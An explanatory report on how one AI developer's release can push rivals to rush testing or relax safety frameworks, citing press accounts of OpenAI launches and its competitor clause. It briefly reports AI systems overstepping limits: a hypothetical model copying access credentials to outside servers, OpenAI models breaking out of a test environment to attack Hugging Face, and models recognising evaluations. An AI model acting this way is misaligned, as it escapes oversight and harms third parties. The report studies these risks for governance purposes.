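# How one AI developer's release can raise the risk from other developers

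## How can one developer's release make another developer's AI more dangerous?

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and they compete for the same customers, researchers and computer chips. When one of them launches a stronger model, the others may respond by rushing out their own, testing it for less time, or relaxing safety rules they had set themselves. The public then faces extra danger from systems that the first company never built. Researchers call this problem race dynamics or competitive pressure, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists it among the risks of AI as "competitive dynamics".

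A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines the term more precisely, as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A release makes a model available to users outside the company, in full or with limits. Under the California law, lending a model to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment.

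A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when it finds them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published one. Nine had set capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. The abilities that appear most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

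OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines two capability levels in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It gave this as one reason its work on safeguards during training had become more urgent.

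### Independent, shared and induced risk

The risks from two developers, A and B, are independent if an accident at one doesn't affect the chance of an accident at the other. For example, A's model might have a hole in its filter against malware requests while B's model mishandles passwords, and each developer would have made its mistake without the other. If each has a 10 percent chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident is 19 percent and the chance that both have one is 1 percent.

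Risks have a shared cause when both models have the same flaw. For example, two firms might use the same training method, which happens to teach models to behave well only while someone is checking. Their models would then tend to fail together. In the extreme case they always fail together, so there might be a 10 percent chance that both fail and a 90 percent chance that neither does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) raises the same concern about essential institutions that all depend on the same models or infrastructure.

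Induced risk is the extra risk from B's systems that exists because B reacted to A. If A had never released its model, B's model would have been safer. This isn't true when the risks are independent. It also isn't true when they have a shared cause, because B would have used the flawed method anyway.

OpenAI described something close to this in its 2023 *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document for the launch of its model GPT-4. The company worried that a race between developers would lower safety standards, spread "bad norms" and bring more powerful AI sooner, and called the combination acceleration risk. The "bad norms" part also covers a kind of induced risk that involves no hurry, in which B copies a careless practice because A adopted it and seemed to suffer nothing.

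OpenAI also hired forecasters with strong track records to predict how changes to the launch would affect acceleration. They expected that delaying another six months or publicizing the launch more quietly would reduce it. OpenAI launched without the further delay. The forecasts are weak evidence of how large the effect would be, since they concerned indicators chosen in advance and OpenAI called its method experimental, but they show that a leading developer treated its rivals' reactions as a drawback of its own release.

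Induced risk can involve any kind of AI harm. A rushed model might help someone build a weapon, escape its operators' control, or fail in a more ordinary way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) therefore classes race dynamics as a "risk amplifier", a pressure that makes every category of AI harm more likely and more severe.

### One case, step by step

Suppose firm B begins testing a new model in early May and plans to launch it at the end of July. In the second week, firm A releases a model that does the same work better. B's sales staff expect several large customers to sign year-long contracts with A, so B's managers move the launch to the start of June, cutting testing from twelve weeks to four. On long unsupervised tasks, B's model sometimes copies its access credentials to outside servers. The shortened testing does not reveal this, and B releases the model without knowing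 about it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20 percent chance the model has such a fault, and that each week of testing has a 15 percent chance of catching a fault that earlier weeks missed. After twelve weeks of testing, an existing fault has about a 14 percent chance (0.85^12) of remaining undetected, so B has about a 2.8 percent chance of shipping a faulty model. After four weeks, these chances are about 52 percent (0.85^4) and 10.4 percent. The induced risk is the increase in B's chance of shipping a faulty model, about 7.6 percentage points.

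The added risk depends heavily on how many faults testing would have found in the lost weeks. If each week of testing catches half of the remaining faults, B's risk after four weeks is about 1.3 percent, and the part caused by A's release is smaller. Any earlier step can also fail. B's customers may be slow to move, or B may save the eight weeks by dropping a feature instead of cutting tests. B may also hurry before A releases anything, since a firm that expects a rival to launch in June has the same reason to hurry in May.

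Besides changing its testing time, B can move the threshold at which its framework requires stronger safeguards, or keep the threshold and accept a weaker safeguard. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports a provision of this sort that lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. B can also release earlier without changing its tests, for example by giving software makers less time to fix the weaknesses its model can find.

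B's remaining choice is how to divide its computing power. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes three uses that draw on the same chips: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. If B moves chips into capability research, it has to take them from serving customers or from safety research. Outsiders would find this reaction harder to spot than an early launch, because B can do it without changing its release date or its written rules.

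### Hazard and cumulative hazard

Danger of this kind builds up over months, so a single probability is an awkward way to describe it. The usual measure is the hazard: the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe at some point in the period is

P = 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718.

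Gan gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month lasting a year. The cumulative hazard, H, is then 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of a catastrophe, P, is about 11 percent. P is slightly below 12 percent because a catastrophe in the tenth month can be the first only if the previous nine months passed safely. The difference between H and P is negligible when H is low but large when H is high. For example, an H of 1.39 corresponds to a P of 75 percent.

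Suppose A's release raises B's hazard from 1 to 1.5 percent a month. Over the year, B's cumulative hazard rises from 0.12 to 0.18, and its probability of catastrophe rises from about 11 to about 16 percent. The extra 0.06 of cumulative hazard is the induced part. This increase does not by itself show that the risks are superadditive, meaning that the risk from A and B together exceeds the sum of what each would pose alone.

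Gan distinguishes two kinds of hazard. State hazard comes from continuing to use a model at a given level of capability, and it builds up each month. Step hazard comes from training a more capable model before anyone has learned how it behaves, and it builds up with each gain in capability. Safety research lowers both. In Gan's illustrative calibration, a year of research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. A developer that hurries reaches each level with less safety research done.

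Slowing down also adds risk, because a slower developer spends more months exposed at each level. Gan gives a special case in which delay increases cumulative hazard over the period. This happens if all the danger comes from models in use, at a constant rate, and safety knowledge simply grows with calendar time. Haste is therefore more dangerous only if the safety knowledge a developer gains by waiting outweighs the longer exposure.

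### The assumption that care costs speed

If testing, safeguards and safety research slowed nobody down, B would gain nothing by cutting them. The argument for induced risk through haste therefore depends on care slowing developers down. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) gave the fullest early explanation of why it might in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI. They define responsible development as testing a system's safety and security, assessing its social effects, and being willing to delay or abandon it. This takes staff and money. It can limit the product, as when a maker caps the speed of a self-driving car, and it can rule out some profitable products. The developer may also lose its first-mover advantage, the lasting commercial gain from reaching the market before rivals.

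Safety work may well speed up development. Their assumption is only that it does so less than the next best use of the same money and people would.

Gan's formulas allow a rough calculation of how much extra safety work would slow a developer down. In his scenario, a developer puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety, and takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the developer doubles the safety share to 10 percent by taking computing power from capability research, development takes about 18 days longer and safety knowledge accumulates about a fifth faster. Gan presents these inputs as assumptions, not as estimates of any company. An 18-day delay seems minor for a developer with no rivals, but it is long enough to lose the lead to a rival two weeks behind.

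Some safety work makes a better product and doesn't slow development. A model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell, so a firm under pressure will keep that part of its safety work. The assumption that safety slows development applies to the precautions that no customer would notice or pay for. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development, and the rules made Unsafe development faster. Such an experiment can show how people behave when safety precautions slow progress, but not whether they do so in a real laboratory.

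### From patent races to a collective action problem

The idea grew out of the economics of patents. From the late 1970s, economists such as Glenn Loury, and Partha Dasgupta with Joseph Stiglitz, modelled firms that spend on research to win a single prize. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues applied similar reasoning to AI in 2016, and Askell and colleagues built on their account of a "race to the bottom". When one company speeds up by spending less on safety, its expected place in the race improves and the others' places worsen. The others then have a reason to cut their own safety spending to catch up. In the end, the companies are in roughly the same places as if they had all been careful, but all of their systems are riskier.

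This is a collective action problem: everyone would be better off if all cooperated, yet each believes that it does better by not cooperating. Askell and colleagues set it out as a game between two firms that either take care or cut corners. A firm's payoff is *a* if both take care, *b* if it alone takes care, *c* if it alone cuts corners, and *d* if both cut corners. If it thinks the other firm will take care with probability *p*, care is the better choice when

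p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

If a = 3, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 1, the left side is 3p and the right side is 3p + 1, so a firm does better by cutting corners whatever it believes about its rival. Both firms end up with 1, when each could have had 3 by taking care. If the courts make careless firms pay for accidents, so that c falls to 2, care becomes the better choice whenever p is above one half. The firm's choice then depends on how much it trusts its rival.

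A release can therefore raise risk in a second way, besides taking customers. If A launches after visibly thin testing, B may lower its estimate of the probability that A takes care from 0.7 to 0.4, which with these payoffs is enough to make B cut corners. Askell and colleagues warn that trust is vulnerable to vicious cycles of this kind. They also admit that their game is crude, because care comes in degrees, firms can neglect safety unintentionally, and one firm often cannot tell whether another is keeping its word.

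Askell and colleagues considered why drug companies, which also profit from arriving early, do not race to the bottom in the same way. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure in established industries make firms bear more of the cost of unsafe products, which keeps safety above a minimum level. When they wrote, little regulation was aimed at AI. They also thought first-mover advantage might be weak or absent in AI, because latecomers can learn from the leader's research and enter a market whose demands and rules are clearer. In that case, developers have less to gain from moving fast or cutting corners. They presented their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios.

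### When safety wins customers

Askell and colleagues describe an opposing view, based on the economics of product safety. Buyers who can tell a safe product from a dangerous one will pay more for the safe one. Accidents damage a company's reputation, bring lawsuits and invite regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers for years therefore has good commercial reasons to be careful, and competition strengthens those reasons. On this view, A's release could make B safer, because if A's model wins customers by failing less often, B has to match it.

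Competition for customers gives developers more reason to prevent frequent, visible faults than rare disasters that fall on outsiders. A business that uses a model every day will notice if it deletes files or invents figures, and may switch supplier. But the business has little way of judging whether the model would help a stranger make a pathogen, and the victims would mostly be people who never bought anything from B. The damage could also exceed what B can pay, so even strict liability would not make B account for all of the risk.

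## Have AI developers cut testing or released sooner because of a rival?

Firm B, which lost eight weeks of testing when A launched, was hypothetical. The evidence about real launches is less complete, and consists mostly of what employees told journalists, usually anonymously, and how company spokespeople replied. Several accounts describe rushed testing in detail, but few attribute the rush to a particular rival's release. In the two most specific cases, the company involved, OpenAI, disputes the link.

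Most of the accounts concern OpenAI. This may be because it hurried more than other developers or because more of its staff talked to reporters, and the published evidence isn't enough to tell which.

### The chatbots that followed ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late November 2022. Google declared a "code red", an internal alarm, and its chief executive Sundar Pichai warned that ChatGPT could threaten the future of Search, according to Goldman (2025). In early February 2023, Google announced its chatbot Bard, and Microsoft presented one for its Bing search engine in the same week.

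Google was almost certainly reacting to ChatGPT, but that does not mean it tested Bard for less time. A company can declare an emergency, move staff onto a project and still run every test it had planned.

For Microsoft, ChatGPT was a partner's product, because Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and built the Bing chatbot on an OpenAI model. The rival it hoped to hurt was Google. The one specific allegation about Microsoft's testing came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who told the press in 2024 that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Microsoft denied this. Even if the allegation is right, it doesn't include a motive, so it doesn't show that Microsoft cut testing because of a rival.

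### GPT-4o and the Google conference

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google was due to open its developer conference, Google I/O. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) reported in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* that OpenAI chose the date to draw attention away from Google's announcements. Their sources were current and former employees and others who knew the company's workings.

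One source said that the safety teams had nine days to assess the model and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. The teams asked Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, but this time she said the date could not move.

A Washington Post story carried by the Sun Journal reports something similar, based on three other anonymous accounts. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new safety framework, and testers squeezed the framework's evaluations into a single week. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. The two stories give different lengths for the testing, nine days and one week, possibly because they count different parts of the work.

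OpenAI's defence has some merit. A representative of the team that ran the evaluations told the Post that a week was enough to complete them, though he conceded that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed for weeks beforehand and had booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had agreed with Murati to launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests found anything alarming. A team can do more in a week of testing after that much preparation. But the representative also said that the team concluded afterwards, "Let's not do it again", and OpenAI promised more time in future.

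Accounts differ on whether the shorter testing let a fault through. Before launch, OpenAI rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk for persuasion, or changing people's minds. Its rules at the time barred the release of any model it rated "high". According to Kahn and colleagues' source, a safety researcher later found results that pointed to "high". OpenAI said those results came from a flaw in the method and that the model's real risk was medium.

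No other launch has a more specific account of motive. Insiders say that the date of a rival's event largely dictated the deadline. OpenAI denies this and says that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. The launch came before the rival's announcement, so anyone who looked only at launches that follow a rival's would miss it.

William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, three months before GPT-4o came out, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. OpenAI may therefore have chosen the launch day because of Google's conference, but given testers little time out of an older habit.

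OpenAI may have rushed its next major model, o1, to impress investors. One person told Kahn and colleagues that Sam Altman, the chief executive, pushed to release it almost as soon as training ended, to show that OpenAI still led the field while it was trying to raise up to $7 billion. Many of Murati's teams thought that o1 wasn't ready, and after its release in September 2024 staff were still doing refinement work that they would normally finish beforehand. Two members of the board's safety committee replied that OpenAI had evaluated the model rigorously and delivered it safely. Competition mattered because investors were comparing OpenAI with its rivals, but no single release by another developer set the date.

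### Six months for GPT-4, days for o3

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models. The article drew on accounts from eight people familiar with the process, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 had six months of testing before its release in March 2023, while some testers of o3, a model designed to reason through problems at length, had less than a week.

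People involved told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. None of the secondhand accounts of the Financial Times report links the hurry to a particular launch by one of these rivals. A tester quoted in Swan's *Safety Versus Profits* gave a slightly different reason, saying there was more demand for the model, so "they want it out faster". A company without rivals would also feel that pressure if its customers were impatient.

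The complaint covered the type of testing as well as its length. Evaluators can fine-tune a model, or train it further on specialist material such as biology data, to learn what a determined criminal could get out of it. This takes custom datasets and outside experts. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model OpenAI released that January, gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but for no newer model. If OpenAI dropped this test for lack of time, counting the days cut from the schedule understates how much testing was lost.

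OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Former staff had objected that OpenAI often tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model still in development. The company answered that these were nearly identical to the models it released. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who disagreed and thought OpenAI should be more cautious with newer models, not less.

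METR, an outside evaluator of o3, reported that it received an earlier checkpoint of the model three weeks before release. It wrote that more thorough evaluations would probably reveal further capabilities or warning signs. Three weeks is short, but it is several times longer than the shortest testing period in the newspaper story.

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so some version of the model existed for almost four months before the public could use it. The December and April versions may have differed, but a tester's few days with the last checkpoint may have been one part of a longer testing programme.

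Other developers published their safety findings late or not at all. Swan notes that Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and that xAI had not yet published one for Grok 3. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because, OpenAI said, it was not a frontier model. The article also describes the competitor clause that OpenAI added to its rules that month. A missing report doesn't prove that a company skipped the tests, but without one, outsiders can't tell how long the tests took.

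### The code red and GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and it outscored OpenAI's best model on several tests. On 1 December, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Four days later, The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved the release of GPT-5.2 forward from later in December to the 9th because of pressure from competitors. Chelsea_Sun (2025), retelling the report, described the change as a response to Gemini 3. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, four weeks after GPT-5.1.

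Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reports that companies such as Notion and Shopify had been trying the model for several weeks. This supports her account, since OpenAI must have finished the model before the memo.

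OpenAI may have built the model over many months, as Simo said, and still brought the launch forward. If the original date was late December, the launch moved up by at most about three weeks. The business customers were checking the model's performance, so their trials can't replace tests of whether it helps with weapons or cyberattacks.

Nobody has shown that those tests got shorter. Garner's *When Speed Beats Perfection* repeats a secondhand claim that managers overruled some employees who wanted more time. Simo said that the model improved on nearly every dimension of safety, citing self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, all problems that ChatGPT's own users would notice.

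The memo is better evidence than the release date that Google's launch made OpenAI hurry, because it came two weeks after the launch and moved staff and computing power. But the change could have raised or lowered risk, since Altman took people off autonomous agents, which many researchers consider riskier than a chatbot. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, later said the company had declared code reds before as a way to focus on one goal.

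Gemini 3 hurt ChatGPT less than Altman had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. Developers have to respond before they know how many customers they will lose, so a rival's release can make them rush even when it does little commercial damage.

### Testers and whistleblowers in 2026

In July 2026 some testers said they were getting far less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes the companies as racing to market but also gives other reasons why testers are struggling. Larger tests use more computing power and cost more. Outside researchers often share one connection to the model with capped usage, so they can't finish a thorough evaluation in the time they have.

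Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thought outside evaluators get short testing windows because companies give them access voluntarily, so they have to stay on good terms with the companies. On his account, testers could remain short of time even if the race between developers slowed down.

That month OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In the weeks and months before, two employees had emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could ship on time. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a September New York Times story, describes messages that the Times had seen, so it is stronger evidence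 of haste than most anonymous recollections.

The story is weaker evidence about the role of rivals. The executives cited a schedule, but the story doesn't explain how that schedule was set. Joshua Saxe, who said that OpenAI cared more about beating competitors than about security, works at another company. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company was committed to safety, took concerns seriously and recognised that it needed to improve its security faster.

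Another press account does name a rival. According to OODA Loop's summary, more than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter said that OpenAI had used increasingly aggressive training methods in a race with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to build models with the strongest cybersecurity skills. Some of them said that colleagues had warned of a breakaway hacking incident. This is the only case in which insiders connect a named competitor with a practice that came before real damage. But they spoke after the break-in, when earlier warnings are easier to remember, and they described a contest that had gone on for some time, without singling out a release.

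OpenAI has sometimes held back models despite competition. At the US government's request, it limited a preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in the United States, and it waited until 9 July to launch the model publicly, as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI says powerful new model to launch publicly on July 9* reported. In late September it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not reliably keep to what users had authorised.

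The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes the timing but gives no evidence that the listing influenced the release date. OpenAI had spent nearly two months on the successor by then, which makes a rushed response less likely.

Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 5.5 on the same October day that OpenAI was extending GPT-6 to ChatGPT's users, and compared Haiku with OpenAI's small GPT-6 model, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*. Neither company could have prepared its launch in a day, but either might have picked the date with the other in mind.

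### Seven weeks at the top

The research organisation Epoch AI combines language models' results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and between then and June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* puts the median time in the lead at about seven weeks.

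The pace at which new models take the lead is a fair measure of the pressure to hurry. A developer that tested a finished leading model for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, could expect three or four newer models to take the lead in turn before its launch. At the pace of 2023, its model would probably still have been in the lead at launch.

The count also overstates the rivalry somewhat because it tracks models, not companies. On Epoch's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scores 157.9 and its successor GPT-5.5 Pro, released seven weeks later, scores 161.3, so one OpenAI model could overtake another. Some margins are also tiny compared with the uncertainty in the scores. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scores 155.6, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scores 155.9, but Epoch's uncertainty range for each spans about ten points.

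### Other reasons for shorter tests

The reported testing times don't all measure the same thing.

| Model | Time reported | Whose time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | six months | the testing window before launch | The Decoder |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | nine days | OpenAI's safety teams | Kahn and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | one week | evaluations under the safety framework | Sun Journal |
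| o3, April 2025 | under a week | some of the testers | Swan |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | three weeks | METR | Swan |
| Unnamed models, 2026 | days instead of weeks | some testers | Axios |

Testing time would have fallen about ninefold from GPT-4 to o3 by METR's figure, and more than 26-fold by the figure from testers who had under a week. But both comparisons set GPT-4's whole testing programme against one group's share of o3's. Testing almost certainly got shorter, since insiders, METR and OpenAI's own talk of efficiency all suggest it, but nobody outside the company knows by how much.

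Automation probably accounts for part of the drop. Once a developer has written questions and a program to mark the answers, it can run them on each new model in hours. Automation doesn't help much with work that needs outside experts or specially made data, and the people who complained in 2025 said fine-tuning tests were among the things that had suffered. Automated tests also become less informative as models learn to recognise evaluations, a problem Chan raised in 2026.

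Smaller steps between models could justify shorter tests too. If a new model is only slightly more capable than one its developer has already examined for months, most of the earlier findings should carry over. Steps have become smaller and more frequent since GPT-4, and OpenAI's score on Epoch's index rose by only about four points from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. The argument fits o3 less well, since it scored nearly six points above o3-mini. Small steps also add up to a large one, and a developer that checks each model only against the last may never repeat the full examination.

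More frequent releases would shorten the testing time per model even if the total amount of testing stayed the same. A company that launches every few weeks can't give each model six months of testing unless it tests several at once. This explanation is harder to separate from competition than the other two, because a developer may be releasing more often to avoid falling behind its rivals.

### What it would take to show that a rival was the cause

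No published study appears to compare developers' testing times with their rivals' release dates. The release dates are easy to get, since Epoch's table lists them for dozens of models, but a rough count from that table shows why they aren't enough.

The table lists at least seven releases by Anthropic and Google from November 2025 through April 2026, from Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Opus 4.7. Of the 181 days in that period, 76 fell within two weeks after one of these releases, so a launch on a random day would have had a 42 percent chance of looking like a quick response. OpenAI launched models on six dates in the period, and two of them fell within two weeks after a rival's release. The two-week test misses GPT-5.2, the case with the best evidence of a reaction, which came 17 days after the most recent rival launch and 23 days after Gemini 3. A four-week window would include GPT-5.2, but it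 would also cover 113 of the 181 days, or about 62 percent. Four of OpenAI's six dates fall within that window, which is about what chance would produce.

A useful study would need to record when each group received the model, which checkpoint it had, when it finished testing, and how many hours of staff and computer time it spent. The hours matter because automation can shorten the testing period without reducing the work. METR's note on o3, which records a three-week period and the use of an earlier checkpoint, comes close to this, but it covers only one evaluator and one launch.

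The researchers would then need to estimate what the developer would have done without the rival's launch. The best source would be the launch date and test plan it wrote down before that launch. If OpenAI's files showed that it had planned to release GPT-5.2 in late December after another week of safety tests, but released it on December 11 without them, that would be nearly conclusive evidence. Unexpected rival launches are more informative than announced ones, because a developer can prepare for a conference such as Google I/O months ahead. The researchers could compare these cases with the developer's own launches at times when rivals weren't launching.

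The possible causes of shorter testing should also produce different patterns. If automation is the cause, testing time should fall steadily whatever rivals do. If the cause is smaller gains in capability, testing time should be shorter when the gain is smaller. If it is more frequent releases, testing time should be shorter when the developer's own last launch was more recent. If developers are rushing because of a rival, testing time should fall further in the weeks around the rival's move, after allowing for the other three causes.

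The number of launches is a serious limit. Suppose that testing periods typically vary by 12 days around their average (the standard deviation, σ) and that a rival's move cuts them by 10 days (δ). The usual formula for comparing two groups, with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the 5 percent significance level, is

n ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²,

which gives about 23 launches with a rival's move and 23 without. For a cut of 5 days it gives about 90 of each. These inputs are invented, but they suggest that the records of one company would not be enough for years, and that a study would have to pool several developers whose testing practices differ.

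## What do developers' safety rules allow when a rival moves first?

Developers keep their testing schedules private but publish their safety frameworks, so outsiders can check what a company's rules allow when a rival releases a model first. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets the developer change its requirements because of what rivals do. A company that uses one lowers its protections because of another company's release, so any extra danger is induced risk. Under other frameworks, which have no such clause, developers compare each new model with what people can already get, so a rival's release can loosen those requirements too.

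### OpenAI's four conditions

The best-known clause appeared in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It set four conditions:

1. OpenAI must first confirm, rigorously, that the risk landscape has really changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
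3. It must assess that the adjustment does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The full framework adds that OpenAI will share information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics, including Max Tegmark, singled out this passage. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology.

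The clause applies in fewer situations than its critics might fear. In the invented case of firms A and B, A's model took B's customers, but nothing suggested that it lacked safeguards, so a clause like OpenAI's would not have let B lower its requirements. B could still have cut its testing from twelve weeks to four, because a framework like OpenAI's requires evaluations and sufficient safeguards but sets no minimum testing time. OpenAI therefore did not need the clause to allow the short testing periods that its testers complained about.

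OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. No regulator or outside evaluator has to agree that the landscape has changed. One condition is that overall risk must not "meaningfully" increase, but OpenAI put no number on that. The Decoder paraphrased the condition as a promise that overall risk would not increase, but the wording could allow small increases.

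Comparing two companies' safeguards is hard because much of the protection consists of filters and account monitoring that outsiders can't inspect. OpenAI's own standard is also vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 text, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse. This makes it hard to tell how far below its normal standard OpenAI has gone.

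### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) attributes the rewrite to the Hugging Face break-in and to evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level, neither of which involved a rival's release.

The changes that journalists described all add requirements. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI was building in safeguards earlier and strengthening them for the later stages of training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes stricter isolation of untrusted code and a monitoring system meant to flag concerns within 30 minutes. Neither article reports a change to the competitor clause.

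Two weeks later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared Astra the first model to meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold and still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards during research, use by its own staff, and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese summary, explains that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and that OpenAI may halt training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. The November document describes OpenAI's practice and doesn't appear to replace the framework. As far as the published record shows, the four conditions of April 2025 still apply.

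The tightening has made the clause more relevant because the new safeguards are more burdensome. Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power the monitored work needs, so a rival that skipped it could do about a fifth more of that work on the same chips. Help Net Security also reports that the stricter security rules have caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Axios that the company felt an urgent need to prepare for similar developments elsewhere. If another developer released a model as capable as Astra with weaker protection, the release would meet the clause's trigger.

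### A second OpenAI framework without the clause

OpenAI now has a *Frontier Governance Framework* in addition to its Preparedness Framework. It is meant to satisfy California's SB-53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it contains no competitor clause. Under this framework, if the risk that remains after safeguards is above acceptable levels, OpenAI may not deploy the model until it has added more protection. SB-53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish, so using the competitor clause in the Preparedness Framework would not free OpenAI from the Frontier Governance Framework.

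The legal document also limits how much a rival's release can change the result of a test for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the middle of three risk tiers if it helps novices make known threats meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 did. That baseline doesn't include a chatbot that another company launched in 2026, so the chatbot can't make OpenAI's model look harmless by comparison.

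OpenAI's cybersecurity tiers are less firm. A model reaches the middle tier if it substantially helps small organisations by "removing existing bottlenecks" to larger attacks. If a rival's model has already removed a bottleneck, OpenAI could argue that its own model does not remove it. OpenAI's risk assessments may also draw on market analyses and lessons from other deployed models. The document leaves the acceptable level of risk to a judgement based on all the evidence, so OpenAI could take rivals into account without a clause that mentions them.

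OpenAI can also change its safety rules. It must present material updates to a committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, and publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

### Anthropic's pause and its lead over rivals

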